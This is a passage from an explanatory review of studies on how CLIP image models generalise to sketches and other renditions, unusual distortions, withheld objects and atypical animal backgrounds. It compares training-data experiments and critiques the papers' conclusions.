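| Rendition | Sketches, paintings, flat graphics, stylised book covers, a stylised object against a plain wall or bedsheet |
| Ambiguous | Collages, images that are mostly text, tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back, a sculpture among real objects |

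"Photographs only" is therefore a slight simplification, because a realistic computer render also counts as natural.

One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, the version of LAION-400M without duplicates. A rough classifier suggested a label for each image, and the annotator checked the suggestions 25 at a time, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 images an hour. The final labels were 49% natural, 26% rendition and 25% ambiguous. Two more researchers then independently labelled 3,000 of the images. The three annotators' majority label matched the original label for 93% of these.

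### Sorting 200 million images

The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images to sort the rest of LAION-200M. They used another 3,000 to set the classifiers' thresholds and 3,000 more to test them. All the classifiers were built on a large CLIP model. The best one for finding natural images was a fine-tuned CLIP encoder with three outputs, one per label. The best one for finding renditions estimated how much more probable an image was under one distribution than under another.

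A classifier's precision is the share of the images it selects that belong to the category, and its recall is the share of the category that it finds. The researchers cared far more about precision, since a few million sketches could spoil a set of photographs. They set each threshold so that precision on the validation images was 98%. This left recall low, at 41% for natural images and 35% for renditions.

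This produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 56.7 million images and LAION-Rendition with 15.7 million. The other 127 million images went into neither set. They include many ordinary photographs that the classifier labeled with too little confidence.

On the 3,000 test images, the natural classifier's precision was 95%, slightly below the 98% target. At that rate, nearly 3 million images in LAION-Natural would not be natural, although some of those would be ambiguous rather than full renditions. The true number is probably lower, because natural images made up only a third of the test images but about half of the LAION sample. Any renditions left in LAION-Natural would help a model trained on it recognise renditions, so these errors make the measured effect of removing renditions too small.

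### Renditions in the training and test sets

The researchers also used the classifiers to estimate how many renditions existing datasets contain. The strict figures below use the 98% thresholds and are lower bounds, while the default figures use the classifiers' ordinary thresholds.

| Training set | Renditions, strict | Renditions, default |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 7.90% | 13.86% |
| LAION-200M after the 2023 pruning for all six test sets | 6.40% | 11.83% |
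| ImageNet | 0.40% | 1.18% |

By the strict count, LAION-200M has about 16 million renditions and ImageNet has about 5,000. The pruning experiment had left roughly three-quarters of LAION's renditions in the dataset.

The real share of renditions in LAION is probably higher than the figure in either column. The strict rendition classifier found only 41% of the renditions among the hand-labelled test images. If it missed the same proportion across LAION, the true share would be about 19%. The estimate from the annotator's labels is 26%.

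The test sets also mix photographs and renditions. In hand-checked samples of 1,000 images, ImageNet-R had 22 natural and 119 ambiguous images, and DomainNet's painting set had 101 natural and 104 ambiguous. DomainNet's photographs included 111 renditions. A model trained only on photographs can get credit for recognizing a photograph in a rendition test, so the researchers applied their classifiers to the test sets as well. This reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847, and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564.

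### Accuracy with and without renditions

The researchers trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder from scratch on all of LAION-Natural, for 32 passes through the data. They trained others on random subsets of 45, 30, 16 and 4 million images. For comparison, they trained CLIP models on random samples of LAION-200M of the same sizes. Without these, a low score on sketches would be hard to interpret, since sketches might simply be harder to classify than photographs. The measure they used, relative corrected accuracy, is the ratio

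$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on } n \text{ natural images}}{\text{accuracy after training on } n \text{ random LAION images}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that removing everything except natural images did not change the model's accuracy, and a ratio of 0.5 means that accuracy halved.

The table gives results for training sets of 57 million images. The natural columns average five test sets: ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs. The rendition columns average seven: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five other styles.

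| Training set | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests | Natural, standard tests | Renditions, standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| Random LAION sample | 36.99% | 39.58% | 37.62% | 40.66% |
| LAION-Mix-13M | 38.97% | 40.78% | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| LAION-Mix-16M | 38.58% | 42.07% | 36.92% | 41.46% |

On the cleaned tests, relative corrected accuracy is 39.72 / 36.99 = 1.07 for natural images and 17.81 / 39.58 = 0.45 for renditions. The model trained on natural images is slightly more accurate than the comparison model on photographs, but its accuracy on renditions is 55% lower. The ratio is about 0.4 on most individual rendition sets and changes little with training set size.

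On the standard tests, the ratios are 0.98 and 0.54. The photographs in the standard rendition sets probably explain part of the difference from the cleaned tests. But cleaning also keeps the images that are easiest for the classifiers to sort, so the cleaned sets may overrepresent the starkest drawings. This selection could also explain why the photograph-only model leads on cleaned natural images but not on standard ones, because the same classifier selected both its training images and those test images. On both the standard and the cleaned tests, removing renditions from the training data reduced CLIP's accuracy on renditions by roughly half.

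### Putting renditions back

The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in its ambiguous images as well as its renditions. Ambiguous images make up between 25% and 64% of the sample, depending on the threshold, though the higher figure includes many ordinary images that the strict classifiers could not place with confidence. A model could learn a good deal about how drawings relate to objects from an image that mixes the two styles, such as a photograph of a hand holding a pencil drawing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect such mixed images to help significantly, but acknowledge that they did not study ambiguous images separately.

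A third kind of training set, LAION-Mix, avoids this problem. The researchers made LAION-Mix-13M by replacing 13 million of LAION-Natural's 57 million images with images from LAION-Rendition. Accuracy on cleaned renditions rose from 17.81% to 40.78%, slightly above the random sample's score. Accuracy on cleaned natural images fell by only 0.75 percentage points, although the model had trained on nearly a quarter fewer natural images.

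This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because both training sets contain only images that a classifier placed firmly in one category. Clear renditions restored the lost accuracy without any ambiguous images. It also makes sense that models trained on LAION-Mix-13M and on the random sample score similarly. If 19% to 26% of LAION's images are renditions, a random sample of 57 million would include 11 to 15 million of them.

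The swap may have changed which objects the images show, as well as their style. The researchers did not control for this, and they expect the two sets to differ. Even if LAION-Natural has few pictures of some objects in the rendition tests, that cannot explain much of the drop, because the natural and rendition tests use largely the same ImageNet and DomainNet classes. The photograph-only model recognised those classes about as well as the other models did in photographs, but not in drawings.

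### Training on renditions only

The researchers also tried the reverse, training CLIP on LAION-Rendition with no natural images. They plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers, so the size of the effect is less clear than in the main experiment. They report that models trained on either set did very well in their own domain and had limited success in the other. A model that has learned what dogs look like from cartoons and clip art therefore struggles with photographs of dogs, just as a model trained on photographs struggles with drawings.

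The two directions aren't directly comparable, because LAION-Rendition has fewer than 16 million images. A rendition-only model is weak on photographs partly because its training set is small, so it is fairer to compare it with a model trained on 16 million natural images, not 57 million.

Effective robustness measures how far a model lies above the line for ImageNet-trained models. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the rendition-trained models lie much further above that line than the models trained on LAION-Natural, but only because ImageNet's photographs serve as the ordinary images and the rendition-trained models do poorly on photographs. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, all the LAION models have similar effective robustness, including those that never trained on natural images. Both axes of that plot show accuracy on photographs, so a model that is bad at photographs in general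 does not stand out. Shi and colleagues had already criticised effective robustness for depending on the reference data, as it does here.

### How many renditions to include

With separate sets of natural images and renditions, the team could vary the mixture while keeping the total number of images fixed. They plotted each mixture's average accuracy on natural images against its average on renditions, and chose the point furthest from the origin as the best. This rule weights both kinds of image equally, which may not suit someone who needs a model mainly for photographs.

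The paper is inconsistent about the best ratio of renditions to natural images. The main text gives a range from 1:3 to 1:1, which means at least as many natural images as renditions. The figure caption gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1, which would mean at least as many renditions as natural images. The plot labels are 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1, which fit the main text if the first number refers to natural images.

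The size of LAION-Rendition supports that reading. It contains 16 million renditions, so a training set with three renditions for every natural image could not exceed about 21 million images. At 57 million images, the mixture with the most renditions is LAION-Mix-16M, which has about 2.6 natural images per rendition. It lies further from the origin than LAION-Mix-13M, at 55.5 against 55.0 on the standard tests. The best mixture available at this size must therefore contain more natural images than renditions, as the main text implies. But the researchers had no more renditions to add, so the true optimum for large training sets could be closer to 1:1.

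A second experiment kept the number of natural images fixed and added renditions a few at a time. The more natural images a model started with, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. So CLIP learns something useful about drawings from photographs, though it learns more from a small number of renditions than from a much larger number of photographs. Adding renditions also improved accuracy on natural images, but only slightly, and the gains shrank quickly.

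Raising the number of renditions in the training set from zero to 13 million, 23% of the total, more than doubled accuracy on cleaned renditions and barely lowered accuracy on photographs. Another 3 million renditions added only 1.3 points.

### How much ability remained

Descriptions of this result vary in strength. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in their abstract that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. Their project page says more mildly that CLIP's performance on images from such domains is "significantly influenced" by similar images in its training set. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* cites the study as showing that CLIP "fails to generalize" once all non-natural images are removed from the training set.

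The photograph-only model could still recognise some drawings, so that last description is too strong if it suggests otherwise. The model's average accuracy on the seven rendition sets, which have between 200 and 1,000 classes each, was 17.81%, about 60 times the roughly 0.3% expected from random guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from renditions that slipped through the filter, but the mixing experiments suggest that some of it is real transfer from photographs. The researchers write in the body of the paper that CLIP does generalise slightly, though much less than people had assumed.

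A supervised classifier is a more useful standard than chance, since such classifiers also recognise some drawings after training on photographs. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on subsets of ImageNet for this comparison. They first checked whether the few renditions in ImageNet had inflated its models' scores. They used the natural classifier, at a looser 90% precision, to filter ImageNet down to about a million natural images, then compared ResNets trained on these with ResNets trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet. They found no significant difference on any test set, so an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on sketches is a fair measure of how well it generalises to a style that is rare in its training data.

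On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural had the lowest effective robustness of all the CLIP models and came much closer to the ImageNet classifiers' line, but CLIP trained on LAION-Mix-13M closely matched CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. The researchers conclude that CLIP's ability to generalise from a single domain drops to levels similar to those of ImageNet models, which is reasonable as long as "similar" isn't taken to mean identical. The evidence comes mainly from those two test sets. On DomainNet, the researchers tested the ResNets only on classes that match ImageNet's but tested CLIP on all the classes, and they warn that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

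Suppose that removing renditions from the training data of OpenAI's best CLIP model cut its scores by the same proportion as on the standard tests here, to 54% of their former level. Its lead over the equally accurate ResNet-101 would shrink from 51 points to 10 on ImageNet-R and from 35 points to 7 on ImageNet-Sketch. Nobody has run this test on OpenAI's model, which is larger and trained on different data, and the 54% is an average over seven test sets. This rough estimate still suggests that most of CLIP's advantage on drawings came from training on drawings, though a modest part remains unexplained.

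### Larger datasets and other models

The largest photograph-only training set had 57 million images, a seventh of the number OpenAI used, and some later CLIP models have trained on billions, so a model might need far more photographs before it learns to recognise shapes independently of texture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that the result would change at larger scales. They report that relative corrected accuracy stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million images, and they point to earlier studies which found that effective robustness depends on the source of the training data, not its size.

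A stable ratio over a fourteenfold range is decent evidence, but going from 57 million to 2 billion is another factor of 35. The ratio also can't stay fixed indefinitely if both models keep improving, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Once the model trained on everything nears that limit, further progress by the photograph-only model must narrow the gap. The data do rule out a rapid catch-up within the range tested. The researchers link the failure to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on easy features such as texture instead of shape, and they argue that adding more natural images is not enough to fix it.

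The team trained CLIP only with the relatively small ViT-B/32 encoder. For other encoders and training methods, they again rely on earlier work, especially the finding by Fang and colleagues that models trained on the same data have similar effective robustness whatever their architecture or loss. This makes it likely that a larger encoder would also lose much of its accuracy on renditions, but the argument is by analogy, because those earlier experiments did not remove a whole style from web-scale data. Training the 28 or so CLIP models in the study took about 8,000 hours on A100 processors, and repeating the experiment with larger encoders would take much longer.

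The researchers expect other domains to behave similarly and suggest that their method would work wherever people can reliably label a small sample. Renditions are convenient to study because texture is a workable way to separate them from photographs. However, they are a very broad category. LAION-Natural excludes sketches, paintings, cartoons and clip art together, so the experiment does not show whether a CLIP model trained on paintings could recognise a sketch.

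## Other tests with withheld styles and concepts

CLIP might still recognise sketches if it has trained on paintings or clip art. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tests this with smaller models and a more controlled design than the photograph-only experiment. Researchers have also made a trained CLIP model forget a set of images, distorted photographs in ways that are rare on the web, and withheld objects such as zebras instead of styles. Most of the results agree with the photograph-only experiment, though the test with distorted photographs is a partial exception.

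### Four mixtures of styles

A team at the University of Freiburg took its training images from two collections. Most of the photographs came from ImageNet-Captions, a set of Flickr photographs that Fang and colleagues had paired with their original text. The other photographs and all the images in other styles came from DomainNet. DomainNet has no captions, so the team generated them from templates. About half of these captions named the style ("a sketch of a lion") and the rest did not ("an image of a lion").

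The team reserved 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, including lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light. It then took each of the five non-photographic styles in turn as the test style and trained CLIP under four conditions. With sketches as the test style, the training data were:

| Condition | Photographs, all classes | Sketches of the other 330 classes | Four other styles, all classes |
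|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-only | Yes | No | No |
| Leave-out-domain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partial exposure, low diversity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial exposure, high diversity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every model has trained on photographs of lions, but none has trained on a DomainNet sketch of one. The test consists of sketches of the 15 reserved classes, with all 345 class names as possible answers, so random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. The researchers kept the training sets for each test style similar in size, so models trained on more styles did not get many more images.

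The natural-only condition resembles training on LAION-Natural, but on a much smaller scale. Leave-out-domain measures domain generalisation, the ability to handle an entirely new style. The two partial-exposure conditions measure compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise a new combination of familiar parts. For example, the model must recognise a sketch of a lion after training on lions and sketches separately. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this question in 2023 but did not test it.

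The next table shows accuracy on the 15 reserved classes for models with a ResNet-50 encoder, averaged over three training runs. Each column is a different test style. The models in the bottom row also trained on the reserved classes in the test style, so their accuracy serves as a ceiling.

| Training condition | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
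| Natural-only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Leave-out-domain | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Partial exposure, low diversity | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Partial exposure, high diversity | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| High diversity plus reserved classes | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

### What diversity achieves

A model trained on paintings and clip art can recognise some sketches. Training on the other styles, with no DomainNet examples of the test style, raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1% on sketches and from 20.3% to 27.4% on clip art.

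The gain depended on which styles the researchers added. In a separate experiment, they started from partial exposure to sketches and added the other styles one at a time. Clip art and paintings helped a good deal, while infographics and quick drawings did little or slightly lowered accuracy. When clip art was the test style, sketches helped most. Diversity seems to help mainly by adding images that resemble the test style, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that having the right images matters more than having images from many sources. Adding other styles didn't improve accuracy on paintings, perhaps because paintings often contain about as much detail as photographs.

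The pattern held with two other image encoders and a different contrastive loss, though some of these models were weak. Adding the other styles raised a small vision transformer's score on sketches only from 5.9% to 8.2%. The team also replaced ImageNet-Captions with CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. The model meant to be trained only on natural images then scored 48.3% on sketches, and adding the other styles raised this only to 51.2%. This is another case of domain contamination, since CC12M, as the researchers point out, already contains many sketches and clip-art images.

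### The gap that remains

Training on the other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the natural-only model and the ceiling for sketches and clip art, about a quarter for infographics, 8% for quick drawings and none for paintings. These shares depend on the choice of ceiling. A model trained on photographs and sketches of every class, without the other styles, reached 50.3% on sketches. With that as the ceiling, the share for sketches falls to about a third.

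The researchers also added back increasing shares of the missing images, from 5% to 80%. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion for four of the styles, and it reached the ceiling only when all the images were back.

The natural-only model's accuracy on sketches was 44% of the ceiling, almost the same as the 45% that Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured for renditions as a whole. The match is partly luck, because the figure was 82% for paintings and under 2% for quick drawings made of a few strokes, but it still supports the photograph-only result. A single average for renditions hides how much the accuracy of a model trained on photographs varies between styles.

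### Why seeing part of a style can hurt

Partial exposure to a style, such as training on sketches of 330 classes, did not give the advantage one would expect over never seeing the style. With low diversity, partial exposure gave worse results than natural-only training on four of the five styles. With high diversity, it was worse than leaving the style out for three styles and better by less than a point for the other two. Many of these differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that partial exposure failed to help and sometimes did harm.

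The researchers suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. Every sketch in the training data belongs to one of the 330 classes, so a model can lower its loss by learning that sketches never show a withheld class, such as lions. That rule is wrong for every test image. To check, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images whose classes were not among the 345 possible answers. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but could no longer link the style to any of the wrong answers.

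| Sketches in the training data | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Of 330 classes that are possible answers | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Only of classes that are not possible answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |

The model reached 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap to the ceiling, so CLIP can combine a known class with a known style reasonably well if its training data don't bias it towards a wrong answer. Users can rarely ensure this, because they choose the class names after training.

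Supervised classifiers had the same weakness. They scored 27.4% on sketches after training without sketches, 22.2% after training on sketches of the 330 classes, and 30.1% after training on sketches of other classes.

The Freiburg researchers use this result to reinterpret the 2023 pruning experiment. That experiment removed close matches to the test sketches but left other renditions, much like the favourable condition here. Compositional generalisation could therefore explain why accuracy on sketches held up, though the researchers say other causes must still be ruled out.

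Evidence from outside image styles is mixed. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested pairings of objects and attributes in synthetic images. Accuracy fell steadily as the pairings went from fully seen to fully unseen. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* used test images with combinations of objects that never occur together in the pretraining data. It found that CLIP's performance on these images could be predicted accurately from how often the individual objects appear in that data. This suggests that CLIP reuses what it learned about the separate objects, although its performance could be predictable and still poor.

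### CLIP and supervised classifiers on the same mixtures

CLIP's slight advantage in robustness over the Freiburg team's supervised classifiers came mainly from the partial-exposure conditions. With high diversity, CLIP beat the classifiers by 6.0 points on paintings and 5.9 on sketches. When the test style was missing altogether, the classifiers were more accurate on four of the five styles:

| Model, test style left out | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
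|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Supervised classifier | 30.8% | 14.5% | 35.7% | 10.1% | 27.4% |

These are raw accuracies, while the team's conclusion about robustness also accounts for accuracy on photographs. Still, these results give little reason to think that training on captions helps a model classify images in a style absent from its training data.

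### Shared features inside the model

The researchers then examined what had changed inside the models that generalised better. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few features from a learned list of 4,096. For each class, they compared the most important features in one style with those in another. Training on the other styles instead of photographs alone raised the overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches, which means the model represented a drawn lion and a photographed lion somewhat more similarly.

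CLIP failed most clearly on quick drawings. With partial exposure and high diversity, it correctly classified 50.7% of quick drawings from classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of those from the reserved classes. The captions were one possible cause, because a model can match a quick drawing to the word "doodle" without relating it to anything else. Removing all style words from the captions moved the vectors for quick drawings closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the reserved classes fell to 0.7%.

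The team therefore examined the layers before the final vector. It estimated how much each neuron contributed to the score for the correct class, kept the top 10% in each layer, and linked each of these to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most, forming a network called a circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles was 0.218 for quick drawings and averaged 0.268 for the other styles. CLIP seems to process quick drawings through partly separate circuits, which work for the classes it was trained on but fail for new ones.

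*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* concludes that generalisation requires enough shared representations and circuits, but this evidence can't establish that. The difference in similarity is modest, and the argument rests largely on one style, quick drawings. These look very different from everything else in the training set, which could cause both the separate circuit and the low accuracy. The researchers did not test whether forcing a model to share circuits makes it generalise better.

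### Making a trained model forget

The Freiburg models trained on far fewer images than OpenAI's. Retraining a large CLIP model for every withheld style is very expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove knowledge from an existing one. They continued training a ViT-B/32 CLIP model with two aims at once:

1. To preserve its general abilities, they trained it on 595,000 captioned web images.
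2. To remove its knowledge of DomainNet, they attached a small classifier that tried to tell DomainNet images from random noise. They reversed its training signal before passing it to the image encoder, so the encoder learned to make the two indistinguishable.

The extra training on captions changes the model too, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns below.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Captions only | Captions and unlearning |
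|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet paintings | 54.4% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7% | 56.8% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |

After unlearning, accuracy on sketches fell by 11.7 points in DomainNet but by only 0.8 in ImageNet-Sketch. Son and colleagues take the DomainNet drop as a sign that the unlearning worked, but a model that had never been trained on sketches would do badly on both datasets. Accuracy also fell slightly more on DomainNet's photographs than on its paintings. The model seems to have unlearned the DomainNet collection more than the styles in it, so this kind of unlearning is a poor substitute for withholding a style from training.

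This also limits what one can conclude from the next step, in which the researchers fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet. Two existing methods for robust fine-tuning, Wise-FT and MIRO, raised ImageNet accuracy to 72.9% and 74.1%, but lowered ImageNet-R accuracy from 52.7% to 43.0% and 33.2%. The researchers' own method, CLIP-DCA, reached 75.1% on ImageNet and 62.2% on ImageNet-R. However, CLIP-DCA trains on 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, such as pixel art, so although it may be useful, its success can't show that a model copes with styles it hasn't seen.

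The results point in the same direction as the photograph-only experiment's but add little support for its conclusion. Son and colleagues suggest that future work could use more sophisticated unlearning.

### Distortions that hardly occur on the web

Another approach is to distort images in ways that are unlikely to appear on the web. ImageNet-C, a standard test of robustness to damaged images, uses blur, noise and compression, which are all common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six stranger distortions and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs. The images were grouped into 16 broad classes, such as bird, chair and snake, so random guessing would score about 6%.

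The LAION-C paper gives indirect evidence, but not proof, that its distortions are absent from LAION. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature vectors of two sets of images, was about 70 between LAION-C and LAION, and about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION. Models were also less accurate on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Neither result is conclusive, because heavy distortion can make images hard to recognise and increase their distance from ordinary images even if similarly distorted images are common in LAION.

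The 58 models tested included a very large CLIP encoder trained on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. It classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly. The researchers also trained a copy on the distortions to check that the images were still recognisable.

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Before | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
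| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts segments and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping figures | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

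As with sketches, the model does far better than chance without examples (57% on average) and much better with them (88%).

For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory over 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had another 2 seconds to answer. The best models roughly matched the best human on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, although people beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become much better at handling unexpected input.

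That conclusion is more optimistic than the photograph-only result, but the comparison favours the models because it sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people for each distortion, and the people had a time limit. The strongest models were also trained on labelled ImageNet images, so they are not zero-shot CLIP. They differ from older, weaker models in size and design as well as training data, so their lead doesn't show that web data made them robust. The study does show that a large web-trained encoder can keep much of its accuracy on images unlike most of what it has seen, which the results from small photograph-only models gave little reason to expect.

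The models also made different mistakes from people. The researchers measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agreed on 80%, $\kappa$ would be 0.375. Between people and models it ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models in earlier work. The newer models had become more accurate without becoming more like people.

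### Withholding the zebra

In October 2026, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues withheld objects instead of styles in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They studied systems that join a separately trained image encoder to a language model through an adapter, a small component that converts image vectors into a form the language model can use. The adapter learns from images paired with text. The researchers asked what happens if none of those pairs includes a zebra, even though the image encoder can classify zebras and the language model can explain what a zebra is.

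They removed a pair if its text named a withheld object or a CLIP model rated its image as likely to show one. For the small systems, they withheld five objects: zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, they used 15 objects and withheld five from each of three models. LLaVA's usual CLIP image encoder has already learned from captions, so they replaced it with one trained only on ImageNet labels. The table shows how often each system identified the withheld objects in new photographs.

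| System | Objects withheld | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small image–text matching model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

LLaVA's wrong answers were often nearly right. It described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colourful kite. It had detected the stripes and the shape but could not name the objects correctly.

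LLaVA's higher score might mean that larger models partly overcome the problem, but the filter may have missed some withheld objects. In an early run, it missed about 20 pairs containing the spelling "tooth brush", and the model then recognised toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved LLaVA's scores. More powerful adapters made little difference to the small captioning model, which still recognised only about 2% of the withheld objects.

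Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between how image encoders and language models arrange concepts. Relationships such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" mostly hold between text vectors but often fail between image vectors, so an adapter cannot infer the position of "zebra" from the objects it has seen. Based on the Freiburg experiments, another possible contributor is that a system trained to name only giraffes and horses learns to choose among the names in its training pairs, just as CLIP assigned sketches to classes it had already seen as sketches.

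As in the photograph-only result, knowledge did not transfer to a case missing from the paired data. The experiment is less direct evidence about CLIP because CLIP trains its image and text encoders together. The small matching model most resembles CLIP because it compares image and text vectors, but its two encoders stayed frozen and only the layers joining them learned from pairs.

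## Animals on unusual backgrounds

CLIP can fail on ordinary photographs, not just unfamiliar styles, if it relies on spurious cues. Results on Waterbirds' composite images suggested this but did not allow a fair comparison with supervised classifiers. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) tested both kinds of model on real photographs of animals. CLIP models lost more accuracy on difficult backgrounds than ImageNet classifiers with the same encoder, and the paper concluded that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these cues. However, it used a CLIP model to select the difficult backgrounds. When an ImageNet classifier is used instead, much of the supervised advantage disappears or reverses.

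### Building CounterAnimal

The team built its dataset, CounterAnimal, in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife photographs, for animals that are also ImageNet classes. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed unsuitable photographs by hand. These included photographs with the wrong label, damaged images, scenes with several kinds of animal, and pictures in which the animal was small or largely hidden.
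3. They gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as snow, grass, water, sky or "human", and dropped those that were hard to label.
4. They ran a CLIP model on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept a class if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the class's easy group and the one with the lowest became its hard group.

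The model in step 4 was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and its prompt was "A photo of" followed by the class name. The finished dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

The CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow, the easy background, and 70.91% of those on grass, the hard one (apparently 123 of 126 photographs and 78 of 110). Accuracy dropped much more for some other classes. It fell from 87.76% to 41.84% for vultures in trees rather than against the sky, and from 68.87% to 1.23% for water snakes on the ground rather than in water.

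The first version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), called the groups "common" and "counter". The later names, "easy" and "hard", are more accurate, because step 4 sorts backgrounds by CLIP's accuracy and not by how often they occur. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses CounterAnimal in its experiments, still describes the easy photographs as animals in their typical habitat.

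Wang and colleagues checked whether the hard backgrounds are unusual. They used a search tool to find the 100 images in LAION-5B, a larger LAION dataset, that best matched each class name, and counted how many showed each background. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 classes in their table. The hard one was more common for seven, including arctic foxes, which appeared 26 times on grass, their hard background, and 23 times on snow. For mink, each background appeared once.

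Most of the hard backgrounds are less common, as the team's explanation requires. But many of the counts are very small (one flamingo on water and none against the sky), and the top 100 search results are not a random sample of the training data.

### CLIP and supervised models with the same encoder

The team tested 28 CLIP models and 15 supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table compares models that share an encoder design. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web datasets filtered much more strictly than LAION. The averages give each of the 45 classes equal weight.

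| Encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 72.94% | 48.74% | 24.20 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, DataComp-1B | 75.96% | 53.74% | 22.22 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
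| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, DataComp-1B | 80.36% | 64.24% | 16.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |

The first row shows the model used to choose the backgrounds, so its 30-point drop is bound to be too large. The other CLIP models still drop more than the supervised model with the same encoder. Weighting every photograph equally, instead of every class, makes the drops larger for both kinds of model but leaves the order the same.

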